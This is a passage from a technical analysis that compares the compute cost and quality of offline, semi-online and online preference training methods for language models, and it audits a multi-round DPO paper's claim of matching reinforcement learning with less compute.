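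A larger reward model improved PPO slightly but required much more compute. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised PPO's average on the best dataset from 62.2 to 62.8, with most of the gain coming from grade-school mathematics. By the same count, the larger model raises compute per prompt from 34NT to about 95NT, mostly for training the reward model.

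### Refreshing the sampler every 1, 5, 10 or 100 updates

Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline, semi-online and online DPO with GRPO, which they ran only online. Every run started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct model. For mathematics, they used about 260,000 problems from the NuminaMath collection and a program that checks answers. For instruction following, they used 1,000 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, from the WildChat dataset, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. In the semi-online runs, they updated the sampler every 10 or 100 steps for mathematics and every 5 or 10 for instruction following.

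The mathematics columns in the table give accuracy in percent. AlpacaEval is a win rate adjusted for response length and judged by GPT-4, and Arena-Hard is scored by GPT-4o.

| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
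| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO did clearly worse on every test. In mathematics, a sampler up to 100 steps old did as well as a fresh one. The evidence for semi-online training is weaker in instruction following. Updating the sampler every 10 steps nearly matched online DPO on AlpacaEval but scored seven points lower on Arena-Hard, well outside the margin of error. Updating every 100 steps was too unstable to use for instruction following. At 32 prompts per step, training would have gone through the 1,000 prompts three times between updates.

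The comparison holds training steps equal, not compute. Every instruction-following run lasted 1,500 steps with 32 prompts per step, or 48,000 prompts counting repeats. The scores come from the checkpoint that did best on validation data. Lanchantin and colleagues don't report FLOPs, running times, or how many candidates they sampled per prompt for DPO. The instruction-following estimates below therefore cover two possible candidate counts for DPO and assume eight rollouts per prompt for GRPO.

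| Method | 2 candidates per prompt | 8 candidates per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, responses stored | 0.78 million NT | 0.80 million NT |
| Semi-online or online DPO | 1.15 million NT | 2.30 million NT |
| GRPO | – | 4.61 million NT |

These figures make the match between online DPO and GRPO more favorable to DPO, which trains on only two responses per prompt. In instruction following, online DPO takes less compute than eight-rollout GRPO unless it draws 20 or more candidates per prompt. In mathematics, where checking answers takes almost no compute, the threshold is 32. GRPO with four rollouts would take half the compute, but it scored 55.7% on Math500, compared with 58.1% with eight.

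Training on the remaining candidates didn't help DPO either. In mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues paired every correct answer with every wrong one and found no substantial change from using a single random pair. With eight candidates, using every pair raises the compute per prompt from 32NT to 80NT.

The offline run used much less compute if it stored its responses, so a larger budget might remove some of its deficit. More passes over the 1,000 prompts would probably help little, since the run had already gone through them 48 times. New prompts would be a better use of the extra compute, and WildChat contains a million conversations. Nobody tested a version with 48,000 different prompts, which at two candidates each would take 1.15 million NT, the same as the online run.

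Mathematics gives a fairer comparison because there are enough problems that one pass takes about 4,000 steps at 64 problems per step. Within a single pass, an offline team that generates its own pairs doesn't reuse any of them, so it uses as many FLOPs as online DPO. The five-point gap on Math500 may therefore be close to the gap at equal compute. It could also reflect tuning, because all the methods used the same learning rate, and the offline run kept its original reference model while the semi-online and online DPO runs updated theirs.

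### Why a longer interval saves time but not FLOPs

Semi-online and online DPO share a row in the compute table because the interval between weight copies affects when the work can happen but not how much there is. With 64 prompts per step and eight candidates each, a fully online sampler can generate only 512 responses before it has to wait for the next version of the policy. With an interval of 100 steps, it can generate 51,200 responses without waiting. Larger batches make better use of the hardware, and new responses can start as short ones finish. The system also copies weights to the generating machines every 100 steps instead of every step.

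A longer interval also reduces idle time. Lanchantin and colleagues trained on 32 GPUs and generated on eight others. If the two groups take turns for equal lengths of time, every GPU is idle half the time. With a longer interval, the training GPUs can start on the first responses while the other eight generate the rest. This reduces GPU-hours and elapsed time. FLOPs stay the same, or rise if the policy learns less from older samples and needs more updates to reach the same quality.

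### How much staleness each method tolerates

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this loss directly in *Asynchronous RLHF*. They trained policies from the Pythia family of open models to summarize Reddit posts, using a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. The policy generated N batches at a time and then trained on them in sequence. With N = 1, every batch came from the current policy, while with N = 64, the last batch was 63 updates old by the time the policy trained on it. Every run made 256 updates with 512 samples each, so changing N within a method compares fresh and stale data at equal FLOPs.

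PPO did best with fresh data. Its win rate fell only slightly at N = 2 but kept falling as N increased. All the PPO runs still lay on roughly the same curve of win rate against KL divergence, and stale data only slowed the policy's progress along it. A comparison at equal KL would therefore have shown almost no harm from stale samples, even though they clearly lowered quality at equal compute.

Old samples hurt online DPO much less than they hurt PPO or RLOO, a simpler policy-gradient method that compares each response with the others for the same prompt. With a 410-million-parameter policy, PPO was the best method at N = 1, but only online DPO still learned a reasonable amount at N = 64. Whether PPO or online DPO does better can therefore depend on how often the system refreshes its samples.

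PPO drew one response per prompt and DPO two, so Noukhovitch and colleagues tested whether the extra sample explained DPO's tolerance of older data. They drew two responses per prompt and fine-tuned the policy on the better one. This best-of-2 training also deteriorated with older data, which suggests that DPO is more robust because it contrasts a good response with a bad one. The result also suggests that filtered fine-tuning may lose more performance than DPO when both sample in large, infrequent rounds.

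Larger policies were more robust to stale data. The 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained with online DPO ended close to the best result even at N = 64, while the 410-million-parameter policy fell well short at N = 16 and N = 32. A larger reward model reduced overoptimization but did not improve robustness to stale data. If the trend continues, larger policies can go longer between data refreshes, although these experiments covered only one task and fairly small models.

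### What asynchronous training saves

Noukhovitch and colleagues then generated samples and trained the policy simultaneously on separate GPUs, so the policy learned from samples one update old. This matched the quality of synchronous training in every comparison below. The percentages in the last column are reductions in elapsed time, except in the first row, where they report only that training was 25% faster.

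| Task | Policy | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 2.8 billion parameters | – | – | "25% faster" |
| Chat, main results | 8 billion parameters | 230 minutes | 142 minutes | 38% |
| Chat, appendix | 8 billion parameters | 213 minutes | 154 minutes | 28% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 1 billion parameters | 218 minutes | 129 minutes | 41% |

The 25% summarization result doesn't measure the benefit of asynchrony alone, because the synchronous system generated text with a slow training library while the asynchronous one used vLLM, a library built for fast generation. Both chat systems used vLLM, with seven GPUs for training and one for generation, so the chat comparison isolates the effect of asynchrony better.

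The paper gives two sets of times for the chat runs, and its timings of individual steps support the smaller saving. A synchronous step took 54 seconds, with 21 seconds of generation followed by 33 of training. An asynchronous step ran both at once and took 39 seconds, which is 28% less time, or a 38% increase in speed. It would have taken 33 seconds, a saving of 39%, if the two processes had not slowed each other down.

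The synchronously and asynchronously trained chat models both beat human-written answers 57.2% of the time, compared with 31.8% before preference training. The asynchronous run generated as many responses and made as many updates as the synchronous one, so it reached the same quality with about the same FLOPs. It saved time by keeping the GPUs busy.

Differences between algorithms were larger than the savings from asynchrony. In the same chat setup, synchronous PPO took 507 minutes, more than twice as long as synchronous online DPO, and its win rate was lower, at 53.0%. Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute the extra time to the value model, which has to be trained and leaves less memory for large batches. They also say PPO was unstable and hard to tune, so 53.0% may not be the best win rate it can reach. Its answers were also about a quarter shorter, which may have lowered its win rate with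 the GPT-4o judge.

In the mathematics experiment, online DPO did at least as well as RLOO with about half the compute. Both methods sampled four answers per problem, but RLOO trained on all four and DPO only on the best and worst. DPO scored 52.2% in 218 minutes, while RLOO scored 50.0% in 385 minutes. By the per-prompt counts, DPO takes 24NT and RLOO takes 40NT to 48NT, depending on whether the system recomputes probabilities.

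### The price of further savings

Asynchronous systems still leave hardware idle when generation and training take different amounts of time. If generation is slower, the training GPUs can make more than one update on each batch. With policies of 410 million and 1 billion parameters, two or three updates raised the win rate for a given number of samples. The extra updates add little elapsed time when the GPUs would otherwise be waiting, but making three updates instead of one raises the compute for online DPO from 24NT to 48NT FLOPs per prompt. The extra updates also moved the policy further from the starting model for the same win rate.

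In the summarization runs with 2.8 billion parameters, training took longer than generation, so the generating GPU was idle half the time. Noukhovitch and colleagues used the idle time to generate four candidates per prompt instead of two, then trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. This roughly doubled the score gap between the two responses, and the policy reached the same win rate in half as many updates. Training ran 2.5 times as fast as in the synchronous system, although part of that speedup again came from the faster generation library.

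This change saves a third of the FLOPs. Using four candidates raises the compute per prompt from 24NT to 32NT, but there are half as many updates. The change again led to a larger KL divergence for the same win rate. The difference shrank as the policies grew but was still visible at 2.8 billion parameters. A team that cares only about measured quality may accept the larger divergence, but one worried about overoptimization or lost abilities may prefer the slower run.

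Later work supports both kinds of reuse, mostly on tasks with checkable answers. The developers of Tülu 3, a family of open models, adopted the one-step asynchronous scheme. Khatri and colleagues' streaming scheme also trains on slightly outdated samples. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* trains again on selected old rollouts. In the 8-billion-parameter example, a new GRPO rollout takes 14NT of compute in all, while another update on a stored one takes about 6NT. Reusing an old rollout is therefore worth the compute only if it is at least 43% as useful as a new one.

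### Equal code, unequal compute

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* compares eight methods in one software framework, OXRL. It trains Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and keeps the data loading, optimizer and evaluation the same for every method. This prevents a method from winning because its authors wrote better code. The paper doesn't equalize the number of responses, the hardware or the running time.

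At 1.5 billion parameters, offline DPO scored 49.1%, below supervised training (54.4%) and online GRPO (58.0%). The GRPO run took six times as long as supervised training and used two GPUs instead of one, so it used 12 times as many GPU-hours. It used more than eight times as many GPU-hours as DPO.

The difference in FLOPs is probably smaller than the difference in GPU-hours. GRPO drew four answers per problem and used neither a reference model nor a reward model, so it needed 32NT FLOPs per prompt, or 40NT if the system recomputed probabilities. Supervised training takes 6NT and DPO takes 16NT. With equal numbers of prompts and similar response lengths, GRPO would therefore use five to seven times as many FLOPs as supervised training and 2 to 2.5 times as many as DPO. The rest of the difference in GPU-hours would come from slow generation and idle hardware, which better software could reduce.

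The 46-fold ratio at 0.5 billion parameters is also based on elapsed time, and the ratio in GPU-hours is about 90. The online run scored 32.5% at that size, against 34.0% for supervised training and DPO. The amount of arithmetic can't explain those ratios, because the online run took 183 minutes, more than twice as long as the online run with a model three times the size. Something else must have slowed it down, perhaps longer responses, more updates or poor use of the GPUs. The 46-fold figure describes that run and shouldn't be used as a general estimate of how much longer online training takes.

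The methods also didn't all learn from the same information. Supervised training used the dataset's reference solutions, while DPO used pairs the model had generated itself. The paper's list of compute requirements omits generating those pairs. This omission is probably minor for any one run. If the model drew four answers per problem, generation would take 8NT, compared with 48NT for three passes of DPO, and many runs could share the same pairs.

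Sharing settings also limits how far common infrastructure can equalize the methods. Every method used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Two other variants of GRPO did far worse than the main one. One reached 39.6%, and the other, CISPO, fell to 5.2%, below the untrained model's 31.2%. A method of the same name was among the best in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. Results therefore varied much more among online methods than between online and offline training, and a study that tried only CISPO would have concluded that online training was useless.

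The online advantage also disappeared on MATH, a harder benchmark. The same 1.5-billion-parameter models scored between 26.5% and 27.0% across all the methods, and the differences were within sampling error.

There are no online results at 3 or 7 billion parameters, and results from smaller models don't reliably predict them, because the ranking of methods can change with size. SimPO, which needs no reference model, was the worst offline method at 1.5 billion parameters but the best at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8%, compared with 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for supervised training.

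DPO on the 7-billion-parameter model took 6.0 GPU-hours, about the same as online training on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 32.5%. The larger model scored 75.8% before any of this training, so most of its lead comes from pretraining. It also takes about 14 times as much compute per token to serve. For a team that can download both models and expects to serve few prompts, offline training of the larger one is clearly the better choice.

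The results of Lanchantin and colleagues are less one-sided. On Math500, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 67.2% without their training, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored 58.7% after online DPO. The smaller model, after training on instructions, led by 62.8% to 43.5% on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as the judge, but the larger one stayed ahead on Arena-Hard. Neither study trained a larger model offline and a smaller one online with the same total compute.

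### What more samples per prompt buy

An offline team can also spend its compute on sampling more candidates for each prompt to look for better pairs. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this with up to 400 candidates per prompt. They sampled from the starting model in a single round, scored the responses with a reward model and trained for one pass with DPO on the best and worst response to each prompt. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model. The compute column assumes a reward model of the same size as the policy.

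| Candidates per prompt | Compute per prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 23.8% |
| 2 | 24NT | 31.9% |
| 5 | 36NT | 45.2% |
| 20 | 96NT | 46.9% |
| 60 | 256NT | 43.0% |
| 200 | 816NT | 43.1% |
| 400 | 1,616NT | 42.0% |

Increasing the number of candidates from two to five raised the win rate by more than 13 points and used 50% more compute. Going from five to 20 added less than two points, and the win rate fell beyond that. Three other models also improved between two and five candidates, by 0.9 to 9.0 points. The number of candidates can therefore matter as much as the choice between offline and online training, and a comparison that doesn't report it is hard to interpret.

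Xiao and colleagues trace the decline to the rejected responses. The scores for a prompt roughly follow a normal distribution, and the worst of several hundred responses is an extreme outlier. The policy can easily learn to tell this outlier from the best response, which lowers the training loss without teaching much about ordinary mistakes. When they chose a rejected response about two standard deviations below the average, the win rate with 400 candidates rose from 42.0% to 49.1%. In practice, the worst of five random candidates is a good substitute.

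Even with that correction, 400 candidates per prompt beat five by only 3.9 points and took 45 times the compute. The gain may be even smaller, because an earlier team had reported 48.2% for DPO on the same model with five candidates, three points more than Xiao and colleagues got when they trained it themselves. Compared with that earlier result, using 400 candidates gained 0.9 points.

At 1,616NT per prompt, this form of offline DPO uses more than 14 times the compute of a GRPO pass. The same budget would cover 33 passes of online DPO with eight candidates per prompt. Xiao and colleagues didn't compare the two, but the flat returns after about 20 candidates suggest that any extra compute should go to new prompts or to sampling from a more recently updated model before hundreds of samples from the starting model.

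### What these studies held equal

| Study | Held equal | Allowed to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Loss, movement from the starting model (KL) | Number of updates, compute |
| Ivison and colleagues | Starting model, labeled pairs | Generation, reward-model training, possibly passes over the data |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, offline against online | Starting model, prompts, learning rate | Reuse of responses, reference-model updates, possibly compute |
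| Lanchantin and colleagues, semi-online against online DPO | Loss and, apart from the choice of checkpoint, FLOPs | Age of the samples, elapsed time |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues, changing N | Samples, updates and FLOPs for each method | Age of the samples, KL |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues, asynchronous chat training | Samples, updates, number of GPUs | Elapsed time |
| *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* | Software, starting model, problems, learning rate | Responses, number of GPUs, elapsed time, FLOPs |
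| Xiao and colleagues | Prompts, number of pairs, training updates | Generation and scoring compute |

The comparisons closest to equal FLOPs change only the age of the samples. In these comparisons, fairly fresh data works better, but DPO can often use samples tens of updates old with little loss. Multi-round DPO for mathematics refreshes its samples even less often, once per round of training. None of these studies let offline DPO spend the full online budget on new prompts and pairs, and the case for offline training depends on that use of compute.

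## Checking a published claim of parity

A reader can check most of a parity claim from published information. The tables, training details and code pages for a paper and its baselines usually contain enough numbers for a rough estimate of compute. If a number is missing, the reader can try a low and a high value and see whether the conclusion changes.

### The procedure in seven steps

1. Identify which kind of parity the paper claims: equal final quality, equal quality at equal compute, or equal quality for less compute. The last two need compute figures for both methods.
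2. List every model that ran, including those that wrote training data, scored responses or labeled pairs.
3. Recover the number of prompts, samples per prompt, tokens per response, passes over the data and rounds of sampling. Code pages and the baselines' own reports often give numbers that the paper leaves out.
4. Look for omitted costs, such as rejected samples, reward-model training, bought or inherited data and abandoned runs, and apply the same rule to both methods.
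5. Recompute both totals in FLOPs and in GPU-hours, then divide one by the other. A rate above the chip's peak speed is impossible, and a rate below 1% of it suggests that the count has missed something.
6. Check the quality comparison. Both methods should start from the same checkpoint, get similar tuning and several seeds, and go through the same evaluation.
7. Replace each missing number with the lowest and highest plausible values. If the verdict changes within that range, the paper hasn't established it.

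The second step alone can change a headline figure. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. They report that this matched training with a verifier in 30% of the training steps, and call it a roughly threefold gain in efficiency. The process reward model has 7 billion parameters, so scoring a 7-billion-parameter policy's rollout adds 2NT to the 10NT or 12NT that the verifier version needs. If both versions sample the same number of equally long responses per step, 30% of the training steps takes about 35% of the verifier version's compute. That excludes training the process reward model, which took three passes over a set of human step labels with only a new output layer trainable, and a fourth with the whole model trainable.

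### What the multi-round DPO paper claims

*Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* (2025) makes the more ambitious claim that multi-round DPO matches the performance of reinforcement learning with significantly less compute. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics, and used 8,000 of the harder questions in the MATH dataset. In each round, the current policy wrote solutions, a program checked the answers, and DPO trained the policy on pairs of a correct and a wrong solution. After six rounds, the model, called DPO-VP, averaged 48.2% on five mathematics benchmarks.

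DPO-VP required running only the policy, its reference copy and the checking program. The paper also describes an experiment in which the much larger DeepSeek-V3 labels 7,500 solutions per round, but that compute doesn't count toward DPO-VP.

The hardware figures are fairly complete. On four A800 GPUs, each round took 2 to 2.5 hours of sampling and one hour of training, so six rounds take 18 to 21 hours, or 72 to 84 GPU-hours. The researchers round this to about one day, which would be 96 GPU-hours. They also estimate three days on a single GPU, or 72 GPU-hours, so the figures agree.

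The paper's comparison table gives 8,000 questions for DPO-VP and for two of its baselines, but omits the number of samples per question. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), who trained the baseline SimpleRL-Zero, published a table with several of the same rows that includes sample counts: 66,000 questions with 32 samples each for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, 150,000 with four for Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, and 8,000 with eight for their own model.

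The reported hours narrow the range for DPO-VP. If solutions average 700 tokens, each GPU would have to generate roughly 1,250 to 1,550 tokens per second for eight samples per question, or 5,000 to 6,200 for 32 samples. Both speeds are plausible for a model of this size generating many responses at once. At 40% of the GPU's peak speed, the training hour is long enough for up to about three pairs per question.

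### Which baselines are comparable

The paper lists six models as RL-based baselines, but only SimpleRL-Zero and PURE-VR (the verifier-only version of the method in *Stop Summation*) can be used to test the claim. They started from the same base model, had no supervised training beforehand, and used questions selected in the same way.

The PURE-VR baseline is ordinary RLOO. The multi-round DPO paper describes it as using the new credit assignment method that Cheng and colleagues propose, but that method only changes how a policy learns from step-by-step scores, and PURE-VR uses only a verifier, which doesn't provide them.

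Three other baselines used more training resources. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct used 2.5 million supervised examples and a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Eurus-2-7B-PRIME started from a model trained on 230,000 examples, and rStar-Math-7B used a search procedure and about 7.3 million examples. Beating them with 8,000 questions is impressive, but it provides little evidence about DPO as an algorithm.

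The sixth baseline, DPO-R1-Zero, is trained with iterative DPO. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) sampled several responses per question and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. A tie between DPO-VP and another DPO model can't show that either matches online training. *Online-DPO-R1*, the release page for these models, also claims that iterative DPO and RAFT are comparable to PPO from the same base model. That is a closer comparison of algorithms because one group released all three, but the claim covers only final quality.

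### The compute in GPU-hours

| Model | Hardware and time | GPU-hours | Multiple of DPO-VP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-VP | 4 A800, 18 to 24 hours | 72–96 | 1 |
| PURE-VR | 8 A100, 1 day | 192 | 2.0–2.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zero, full run | 32 A100 or H100, 1.5 days | 1,152 | 12–16 |
| SimpleRL-Zero, stopped halfway | 32 A100 or H100, about 18 hours | 576 | 6–8 |

The PURE-VR figure comes from the multi-round DPO paper. The A800 is a version of the A100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between GPUs, so hours on the two are roughly interchangeable.

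The paper lists 32 H100s for SimpleRL-Zero, but the code page by Zeng and colleagues, *Simple Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning*, gives the GPU type only as "H/A100". If all 32 were H100s, and each H100 hour counts as three A100 hours, the full SimpleRL-Zero run took 36 to 48 times as much GPU time as DPO-VP.

According to the same page, the full run had 120 steps, but Zeng and colleagues got satisfactory results after about 60, in less than a day. If the score at step 60 was already close to 48.2%, the shorter run is the fairer comparison.

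Later work by the same project shows how much the compute for online training depends on the setup. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) covers reinforcement learning from ten base models, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its code page, *simpleRL reason*, reports training models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on 8,000 examples with 16 H100s, for about 100 steps in 15 hours. This took 240 GPU-hours, about a fifth of the original run's total, for almost as many steps. The recipe and final scores may differ, so the later figure can't simply replace the earlier one, but 1,152 GPU-hours shouldn't be treated as the amount online training requires in general.

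### The compute in FLOPs

A FLOP count needs more assumptions. DPO-VP covered 48,000 questions, counting repeats. At the low end, it sampled eight solutions per question and trained on one pair, which takes 32NT FLOPs per question. At the high end, it sampled 32 solutions and trained on three pairs, which takes 112NT.

SimpleRL-Zero used PPO with a checking program, and each rollout takes about 20NT, including the value model and a reference pass. The code page's summary omits the number of questions per step, so the low estimate assumes 128, or about two passes over the data in 120 steps, and the high estimate assumes 1,024, or about 15 passes.

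| | DPO-VP, low | DPO-VP, high | SimpleRL-Zero, low | SimpleRL-Zero, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses sampled | 384,000 | 1,536,000 | 123,000 | 983,000 |
| Sampling, million NT | 0.8 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Everything else, million NT | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 17.7 |
| Total, million NT | 1.5 | 5.4 | 2.5 | 19.7 |

From these totals alone, SimpleRL-Zero could have used between half and 13 times as much compute as DPO-VP. The training hours narrow this range. With 700-token responses, the low estimate for SimpleRL-Zero would mean its GPUs ran at less than 1% of an A100's peak speed. The high estimate gives about 7%, close to the 7% to 9% implied by the low estimate for DPO-VP. Online training often leaves GPUs idle, so the low estimate is possible, but the true figure is probably much nearer the high one. At the high estimate, SimpleRL-Zero used 4 to 13 times as many FLOPs as DPO-VP, or 2 to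 6 times as many if it had stopped at step 60.

The saving over PURE-VR is less certain. A twofold difference in GPU-hours can come entirely from software, as when OPPO's rescheduling nearly halved the running time of PPO. Counting the GPU-hours spent on tuning could also close the gap. The DPO-VP researchers raised the sampling temperature, which makes responses more varied, from 0.7 to 1.0 after three rounds and to 1.2 for the last round, because they had seen performance level off after the third. If they learned this from a separate six-round trial, the total for DPO-VP doubles to between 144 and 192 GPU-hours, though PURE-VR presumably needed trial runs too.

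### Whether the scores are equal

DPO-VP averaged 48.2%, compared with 48.8% for SimpleRL-Zero and 47.7% for PURE-VR, the two comparable baselines. The researchers took SimpleRL-Zero's scores from its own report. They mark PURE-VR's scores as reproduced, which probably means they evaluated the released model. They use the same mark for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which they couldn't have retrained because part of its data is private. So they probably didn't train either baseline themselves or tune it for DPO-VP's budget.

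Mixing quoted and new scores matters because evaluations differ. On MATH500, the untrained base model scores 64.8% in the multi-round DPO paper but 52.4% in the report by Zeng and colleagues. On AMC23, it scores 37.5% in the DPO paper and 52.5% in the report. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the DPO paper's score is 3.7 points higher for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and 2.9 points lower for Eurus-2-7B-PRIME. The 0.6-point gap between DPO-VP and SimpleRL-Zero is far smaller than these differences.

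Averaging also gives every benchmark equal weight, although AIME24 has 30 questions and OlympiadBench has 675. Multiplying each percentage by the number of questions in that benchmark gives the number of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Questions | DPO-VP | PURE-VR | SimpleRL-Zero (quoted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 | 374 | 399 | 386 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 96 | 100 | 91 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 249 | 283 | 254 |
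| AMC23 | 40 | 27 | 24 | 25 |
| AIME24 | 30 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| All questions | 1,517 | 754 | 812 | 766 |

DPO-VP has a higher average score than PURE-VR across the five tests because it solved five more questions on the two smallest, but it solved 63 fewer on the three large ones. Over all 1,517 questions, PURE-VR is ahead by 3.8 points, about twice the standard error. This is the only comparison in which the same team evaluated both models. Each method had only one training run, so a different seed could change the result. But these scores are better evidence that DPO-VP fell somewhat short of online training than that the two were equal.

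The choice of baseline also affects the verdict. In the multi-round DPO paper, "RL-level" means the level of two simple RL recipes. The best model in *Stop Summation*, which combined step-by-step scores with verifiable rewards for 10% of the data, averaged 53.3% on the same five benchmarks, five points more than DPO-VP. That model also needed human step labels and a trained process reward model, so the comparison isn't like for like, and the multi-round DPO paper cites an earlier blog version of *Stop Summation*.

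The result may also depend on the base model. In the paper's single-round experiments, the best DPO variant raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 56.7% to 64.0%, but Llama 3.1 8B's only from 25.4% to 26.5%. *SimpleRL-Zoo* cautions that Qwen2.5 models may be unrepresentative because they already follow instructions and check their own work before reinforcement learning.

### The verdict and the experiment that would settle it

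The results support a narrower claim than the paper makes. Multi-round DPO raised this base model's average by 16 points in under 100 GPU-hours, and it probably used several times less compute than SimpleRL-Zero. It can also run on one 80-gigabyte GPU, while Zeng and colleagues put the minimum for their PPO code at six, a configuration they hadn't tested. Needing fewer GPUs helps a small team, though the advantage is in memory more than total compute.

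The numbers don't establish that DPO reaches a given score with less compute than online training. PURE-VR used about twice the GPU-hours and solved more questions, so the two models could lie on the same curve of quality against compute. It is also unclear whether DPO would keep up in longer runs, and the researchers write that DPO lacks exploration and the potential for sustained improvement.

A team could answer most of this by training multi-round DPO and RLOO from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 8,000 questions and the same four GPUs, with equal tuning and three seeds each. Every run would continue to 160 GPU-hours, about twice DPO-VP's budget, with a checkpoint every 20 GPU-hours and a log of all tokens generated and trained on. The six final runs would take 960 GPU-hours, less than the single SimpleRL-Zero run. If RLOO reached DPO's 80-GPU-hour score with no more FLOPs than DPO had used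 by then, the claim that DPO needs less compute would fail. If RLOO needed clearly more FLOPs in every seed, the claim would hold for this model and these questions.

### What a paper should report

Nearly all the uncertainty in this audit comes from a few missing numbers that the researchers would have had in their logs. To let others match its compute, a paper should give, for every method it compares:

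- the number of prompts, samples per prompt, rounds and updates per sample, with rejected samples included
- the total tokens generated and the total tokens trained on, with prompt tokens listed separately
- the size of every model that ran, and what it was used for
- the type and number of GPUs, with hours split into generation, scoring and training
- the number of tuning and abandoned runs, and their GPU-hours
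- the starting checkpoint, and the origin of any inherited data or reward model
- whether the researchers retrained each baseline, evaluated a released model or quoted a score
- the score of each seed on each benchmark, with the number of questions
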